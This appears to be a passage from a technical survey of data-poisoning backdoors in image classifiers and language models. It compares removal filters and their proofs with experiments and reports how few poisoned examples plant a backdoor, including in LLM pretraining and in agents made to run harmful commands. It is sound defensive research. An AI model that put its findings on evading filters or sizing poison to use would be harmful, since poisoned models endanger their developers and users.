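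Xu and colleagues use the image-text model CLIP to find suspicious examples. When they tested the parts of their method, only continuing training on the examples they judged clean left attack success at an average of 86% across their CIFAR-10 attacks. The full method also trains the model to stop giving the attacker's label to suspicious examples and to follow CLIP's predictions on them, which brought the average below 1%. A developer who filtered the data well but only continued training would therefore have kept most of these backdoors.

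Their theorem assumes that CLIP gives false labels a low probability. That assumption is doubtful on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes, where CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, little better than guessing. One attack with false labels still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. The success rate of another attack on the same data fell to 0.1%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the scores from the developer's own model.

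### Poison designed to look ordinary

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, designed an attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data. They start with a photograph of the target class and change its pixels so slightly that it looks the same to a person and its label remains correct. They choose the changes to move a network's representation of the photograph close to that of a source-class photograph with the trigger.

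For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 100 such images to 800 clean ones and trained the last layer of an existing network to tell the two classes apart. On average, the model classified 98% of clean test images correctly but only 44% of source images with the trigger.

They then specified which class contained the poison and had the spectral filter delete 135 of that class's 900 images. It removed 55 poisoned images in one pair, eight in another and none in the remaining eight pairs. Deleting 135 images at random would have removed 15 poisoned ones on average. In those eight pairs, the filter did worse than chance and raised the poisoned share of the class from 11.1% to 13.1%.

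Saha and colleagues did not retrain the models after filtering, so their experiment measures only the remaining poison and the clean loss. It doesn't contradict the separation lemma, because their plots show little separation between the clean and poisoned images. The setting also removes one of the filter's advantages, since Tran and colleagues rely on training to amplify the trigger's signal in the inner layers, and here those layers stayed fixed.

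### Sever and average error

Sever filters gradients instead of representations, and its theorem concerns the model's average loss on clean data. The experiments also measured the model's error. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a spam classifier on Enron emails with 1% poison. The test error was 7.4% with Sever, 13.4–20.5% with other outlier filters and 3% for a model trained without poison. On a drug-design task with 10% poison, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever, 1.51–2.33 with the other filters and 1.23 without poison.

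Sever prevented much of the damage, but on the spam data, 1% poison still raised the error by 4.4 percentage points. The theorem's bound for such classifiers is too loose to predict this figure. The theorem also allows the adversary to remove points as well as add them, while in the experiments the adversary could only add them.

None of these figures measures a backdoor. Tran and colleagues tried robust training methods of this kind on their backdoored images and found that the methods could not reliably detect the poison.

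### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of spectral filters on models that write or analyse computer code have had mixed results. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applied a spectral filter to three code-writing models, using poisoned examples with no explicit trigger. It measured detection by *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. A perfect filter scores 1. The best result was 0.34, when 20% of the data was poisoned.

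That is hardly better than having no filter. Flagging every example would catch all the poison, and 20% of the flags would be correct, for an F1 score of 0.33. For two of the three models, detection improved as the amount of poison grew, as the theory predicts, since more poison adds more variance. But the paper concludes that spectral methods perform poorly at any level of poisoning if the representations don't separate.

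*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) varied the filter's settings and found that the usual ones were not the best, especially against newer attacks. Deleting 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the attack success rate after retraining by 24.45% on average, and the models' performance on clean data changed by less than one point.

In some cases, however, the attack was weaker after deleting 10% than after deleting 15%. If both deletions use the same scores, the top 15% includes the top 10%, so the larger deletion cannot leave more poison. The difference must then come from the extra clean data lost or from chance in retraining. This is further evidence that less remaining poison doesn't always mean a weaker backdoor.

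For large language models, *GradSentry* (2026) reports much better results. It computes a gradient for each training example during fine-tuning and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over its component directions. Poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones. The filter caught every poisoned example and reduced attack success to zero in every data set and attack tested, whether fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights or trained only a small set of added ones.

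Although it is also called spectral, this method examines each example's own gradient rather than looking for a direction in which the whole data set varies too much. The theorems about robust means and covariances therefore don't apply to it. Typical scores also differed between models, so a cut-off chosen for one model might not suit another.

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested a clustering filter on a system that recognises spoken commands, with sounds such as a clap or a whistle as triggers. The filter removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. Under the assumption that the attack targeted only one class, it usually removed less than 0.5% of the clean data. Across ten repetitions that each left 54 poisoned recordings, attack success still varied noticeably, with a standard deviation of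 5.8 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for clean accuracy.

TraceGuard's results on image-text data are similar. Although it removes almost all the poison on average, the attack measure after training was at most 1% in only 13 of the 19 set-ups. Li and colleagues also found that it failed to detect some attacks designed with full knowledge of the filter.

#### Tests that make filtering easier

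The way experimenters assemble a test can favour the filter. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors in spiking neural networks, which process signals as brief pulses. In one test, its attack poisoned 10% of the target class. The filter evaluation kept all 592 poisoned examples but only 3,000 clean ones, which raised the poisoned share to about 16.5%. At the same separation, this increases the poison's contribution to the variance by about half. The spectral filter's quota also used this higher share, which a real developer would not know.

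The paper states that its set-up helped the filters, but they still did badly, with only one positive detection result in all its tests. That advantage makes their failure more convincing than a success would have been.

A test without poison can reveal another weakness, false alarms on clean data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines a spectral score with clustering to check medical images. The clustering step always splits a class into two groups, even if every image is clean, so without a safeguard it reports a suspicious group in every class. The paper adds a safeguard but still finds false alarms on clean data, so it includes tests with 0% poison. A filter that always removes a fixed number of points needs such tests too, because experiments that always include poison don't show how much harm the filter does when all the data is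 clean.

### What tests against known attacks can establish

A count of removed poison is exact for the data set in the experiment. Repeating the experiment with random triggers also gives some information about other triggers of the same kind. For example, the filter stopped the backdoor in all 18 of Tran and colleagues' runs with 250 images. If those runs were independent random draws from one family of attacks, we could say with 95% confidence that the filter would fail against at most 15% of that family. The actual evidence is weaker, because they chose some of the class pairs by hand.

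An adversary who knows about the filter can look for attacks it misses, so a low failure rate over random triggers gives little protection. A single failure can rule out a bound over all attacks, which no number of successful tests can establish. The experiment by Saha and colleagues shows that the spectral filter, with a quota of 135, cannot guarantee removing even one of 100 poisoned images from a class of 900.

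Tests in which the adversary knows the defence are more informative, but they cover only the evasions that the experimenters thought of. Xu and colleagues tested weakened triggers and mixed images against their own defence and found that these evasions failed, but someone else might find one that works better.

### Where practice departs from the proofs

Even against attacks that satisfy a theorem's assumptions, the experiments usually test a different procedure from the one in the proof.

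| In the proofs | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| The filter repeats until no direction has suspiciously large variance. | The spectral filter and SPECTRE delete images once. |
| A random threshold decides which points to delete. | The filter deletes a fixed number of the highest scorers. |
| The developer knows an upper limit on the contamination. | The quota comes from the exact number of planted images. |
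| The sample is large compared with the number of dimensions. | A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, with up to 4,096 numbers each. |
| The points are independent draws from fixed distributions. | The network computes representations of images it has trained on. |

Diakonikolas and colleagues state that Sever's theory requires both the random threshold and the repetition. A single round without a stopping test doesn't even guarantee that the mean is accurate.

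SPECTRE contains a filter that repeats until a test is passed, but uses it only to estimate the mean and covariance. It doesn't use the filter's record of which images were rejected. Instead, it scores all the images again and deletes its quota in one round, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Knowing the exact amount of poison is a considerable advantage. If a developer assumes 100 poisoned images when there are 500, deleting 1.5 times the assumed number removes 150 images and leaves at least 350 poisoned ones, however good the scores are. Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE is not sensitive to the multiplier of 1.5, but a developer's guess could be wrong by a much larger factor.

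The shortage of data also makes SPECTRE depend heavily on how many dimensions it keeps. With 20 dimensions in every test, it removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. With 100, it removed 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case. Using a heuristic to choose the number for each data set raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. Much of SPECTRE's success therefore depends on a heuristic that has no guarantee.

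The lack of independence seems to matter less, at least when SPECTRE chooses the dimensions. In theory, it should split the images into two groups and use each group to choose the dimensions for the other, so that the choice does not depend on the images it is applied to. Hayase and colleagues tried this and found no improvement.

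## Evidence on how few remaining poisoned examples are enough

A limit on remaining poison protects a developer only if it is below the amount needed to plant a backdoor. That amount ranges from a single example to hundreds of thousands of documents, depending on the model, the trigger and the behaviour. In most of the experiments that varied both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data, the number mattered far more.

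### Images in one class

Hayase and colleagues measured how attack success on CIFAR-10 changes with the number of images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger. The attack succeeded 89% of the time with 250 poisoned images and 63% with 125, but became ineffective at around 64, or 1.3% of the class. Success rises so steeply that a guarantee on the number of remaining poisoned images can be useless if it is loose by a factor of two.

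The network can learn this backdoor from roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images, a range in which the spectral filter of Tran and colleagues fails to detect the attack. SPECTRE detects it in this range for the one-pixel trigger.

Sixty-four images is not a safe limit in general. The threshold is probably lower for the pairs of classes where 125 images gave a success rate above 90%. The images left after filtering are the ones with the lowest scores, not a random selection, so the curve may not predict how much harm they do.

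### 250 documents in a language model's training data

Language models learn mainly in *pretraining*, by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In earlier experiments on poisoning this text, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested a fixed number of documents instead (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran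 every combination three times, which made 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger means the text is visibly degraded.

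With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed in all of them.

| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, yet the attack works equally well. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show that the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The threshold for this attack therefore seems to be between 100 and 250 documents.

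Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same *batch*, the group of examples used for a single training update, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over several updates. The pattern also held in *fine-tuning*, the later training on a smaller data set, when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

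The study is limited because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and according to an appendix, the pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reasonably concludes that the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents can plant a complex behaviour in a leading model.

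### Why a percentage is the wrong limit

Suppose an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents and a filter removes 99% of them. The remaining 250 are enough to install the gibberish backdoor. An attacker who knows roughly how good the filter is can compensate by planting a hundred times as many documents as the backdoor needs.

A limit on the poisoned share of the filtered data has a different weakness, because it permits more poison as the data set grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a guarantee that allows 0.001% of the tokens to be poisoned would permit about 70 of them in the smallest model's training text, too few for this attack. It would permit about 1,550 in the largest model's text, six times the number that worked.

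Clean text dilutes the poison so little because it rarely contains the trigger. Clean data sometimes even strengthens a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". The classifier then classified 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. The clean images showed the same digits without the label "7", so the classifier could no longer predict that label from the digits alone and had to rely on the patch.

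Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model. If there are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean examples of the same kind, the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

The larger the constants a and c are, the less readily training attributes the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, the illustrative values, then 5,000 poisoned examples have a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. Once clean data is plentiful, the last term becomes negligible and the strength depends only on n_p. It falls to about 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.06 for 100.

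The formula is a simplification. In the language-model experiments, adding clean data again weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The formula may still explain why the number of poisoned examples predicts the harm better than their share of the training data, and why training a model on suspicious examples alone is a poor test of whether they are harmless.

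The poisoned share of the training data is still a natural measure for poison that lowers a model's overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, relates this share to how much worse a model predicts clean text, but does not measure backdoors.

### Other behaviours need other numbers

Later work confirms that the number of remaining poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), an attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter model during short fine-tuning succeeded about half the time with 19 poisoned examples and over 90% of the time with 23. In that setting, a filter that left 23 examples instead of 19 would leave a reliable backdoor rather than an unreliable one.

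In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that uses software tools, varying the number of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. That never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and was common from about 1,000, whatever their share of the data. A run below 90% is not necessarily safe. With one combination of counts, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in random seed.

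Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour, running a harmful command in response to a trigger, which also had to survive later training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the model on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. They counted a prompt as a success if the model ran a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. In a model with four billion parameters, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, gave a 20% success rate with a rare trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate was 1.4%.

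| Setting | Little or no effect | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-pixel trigger | about 64 images | 125 images (63% success) |
| Pretraining, gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Short fine-tuning run | fewer than 15 examples | 23 examples (over 90%) |
| Fine-tuning, hidden tool use | no reliable backdoor below 750 examples | about 1,000 examples |
| Pretraining, harmful command | 2,500 documents (1.4%) | 500,000 documents (20%) |

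For the harmful command, a filter that removed 99% of 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 5,000. Judging by the smaller doses that Hu and colleagues tested, this might cut the attack's success rate from 20% to around 1%, but an attacker may need only one success among many users. Hu and colleagues conclude that "filters need to have near-perfect recall", meaning that they must catch almost all the poisoned documents.

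The experiment used the same amount of training text throughout, so it can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters for this behaviour. The choice of trigger made a big difference. With ordinary file paths as the trigger, 0.1% poison gave a success rate of 93% in the same model. The rate was only 13% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so an amount of poison that looks tolerable in a small test model may be harmful in a larger one.

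### When one example is enough

For some simple models, a single poisoned example can be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an attacker who doesn't know any of the clean examples. Earlier proofs for a single poisoned example assumed an attacker who knows the whole clean data set or its exact distribution.

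This attacker still needs to know the number of clean examples n, an upper limit R on their length as vectors, the type of model, the training algorithm, the range of the model's outputs and the regularization constant C. This constant sets how important fitting the examples is during training, relative to keeping the model's weights small.

Consider a linear classifier that multiplies an input by a weight vector and chooses the class by the sign of the result. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example of length r in that direction, with the target label +1. The proof shows that training must give this example an output of at least 1:

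1. Suppose the output were lower. The hinge loss would then still pull the weights towards the poisoned example, which would contribute Cr² to its own output.
2. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every clean example. If the cosine of the angle is never larger than τ in size, the clean examples can lower that output by at most CnτRr in total.
3. If r is large enough that Cr² − CnτRr exceeds 1, the output must be above 1 after all, which contradicts the assumption.

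At test time, the attacker adds a large multiple of the poisoned example to any input. If clean outputs never fall below −B, adding B times the poisoned example raises the output to at least zero, and the classifier chooses the target class.

For 5,000 images of CIFAR-10's size, τ is about 0.08 with 95% probability, so the proof requires a poisoned example about 400 times as long as the longest clean image, which any reasonable filter would notice. But the proof assumes that every clean example counteracts the poison as strongly as possible. If the attacker knows a direction in which clean data is always zero, such as a pixel that is always black, a length just over 1/√C is enough. The backdoored linear model then behaves exactly like a clean one on clean inputs.

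The theorem for neural networks covers those with very wide layers, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and no bias terms (constants added at each layer). Without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so a large enough trigger outweighs the image it is added to. Ordinary networks have bias terms, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It also requires the attacker to know how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example.

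In experiments on seven data sets, one poisoned example planted a backdoor that worked on every classification input containing the trigger. On CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell vehicles from animals, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger was about four times that length, a much larger change to an image than a small yellow sticker.

Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch the poisoned example. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on the example's length. One example of length r among n adds about r²/n to the variance in its direction. If R is the longest clean length and n = 5,000, an example of length 400R adds 32R², far more variance than clean data can have in any direction. An example of length R adds only 0.0002R², and a variance test would miss it unless the clean data varied even less in that direction.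 SPECTRE might miss it too, because it begins by discarding the directions with the least variance.

### A little poison in every round

Small amounts of poison can also add up when some keeps getting past the filter, which Wang and colleagues call *backdoor leakage*. In their federated training runs, 3% malicious clients were enough to defeat every competing defence within 12,000 rounds. They tested one version of SPECTRE that filtered gradients and another that filtered representations, and the second lasted longest of all the competing defences.

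If 3% of clients are malicious and each round uses 50 clients, the malicious ones make about 18,000 contributions over 12,000 rounds. A filter that stops 99% of these lets about 180 through. That is an average of one every 67 rounds, so almost every round contains no malicious contributions after filtering.

The defences failed sooner when more clients were malicious. With 15% malicious clients, the attack success rate on handwritten characters was about 99% after 1,200 rounds under both versions of SPECTRE. On CIFAR-10, it was 76% under the version that used representations and 88% to 94% under the other competing defences.

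Wang and colleagues' own method, *shadow learning*, kept the rate at 0.7% and 1.4% in these two tests. It uses a second model for inputs that the main model assigns to the target class. The second model trains only on filtered contributions, stops training early and restarts from random weights when the data changes. This prevents poison from building up in a single model over the whole run.

A guarantee for one round therefore does little to limit the number of malicious contributions over a long run. Even a guarantee that at most one malicious client gets through per round would allow 12,000 malicious contributions over 12,000 rounds.

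### What the proofs allow

The next table shows what the removal theorems give in two cases if each theorem's conditions hold. The first case is a class of 5,000 images, with 250 poisoned. The second is 250 million documents, roughly the size of the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, with 25,000 poisoned.

| Guarantee | Poisoned images that may remain | Poisoned documents that may remain |
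|---|---|---|
| Counting argument for randomised filters | 250 | 25,000 |
| Spectral separability, deleting 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples | 112 | about 12,500 |
| Spectral separability, deleting twice that number | 12 | 2 |
| Gaussian theorem of Wang and colleagues, with m = 3 | 0.6 times an unknown constant | 0.00025 times an unknown constant |
| Scoring rule with an assumed miss rate of 5% | 37 | 1,500 |
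| *Amount that worked in experiments* | *125* | *250* |

The counting argument gives no protection in either case. The scoring rule is sufficient for images but not for documents, because it limits the share of the poison that gets through. Deleting twice as many examples as were poisoned leaves few enough poisoned examples in both cases, since spectral separability limits the share of the poison that is missed to ε, which shrinks as poison becomes rarer.

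The conditions are then hard to meet. For the documents, ε is 0.01%, and Tran and colleagues' lemma requires the clean and poisoned means to be 245 standard deviations apart. Wang and colleagues' theorem requires a separation of only about 3.2 standard deviations times another unknown constant. But even for one-dimensional data, it requires on the order of a trillion documents, 4,000 times as many as the collection contains. For the images, the theorem's bound falls below 64 only if the constant in the table is less than about 110.

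A guarantee is strong enough if it keeps the total number of poisoned examples that a model is trained on below the smallest number with which any attack can succeed. For neural networks, experiments can show that a given number is enough for an attack to succeed, but they can't show that a smaller number is safe.

For a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, it is sometimes possible to calculate how many poisoned examples can safely remain. In a direction where clean data has no component, each poisoned example of length r can add at most Cr to the weight. If k of them remain, a trigger of length t in that direction changes the output by at most kCrt. With C = 0.001 and both lengths equal to 5, twelve remaining examples can change the output by at most 0.3, which is too little to flip an output of −1. With C = 1, the limit is 300, and a single example of that length is enough to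 plant a backdoor.
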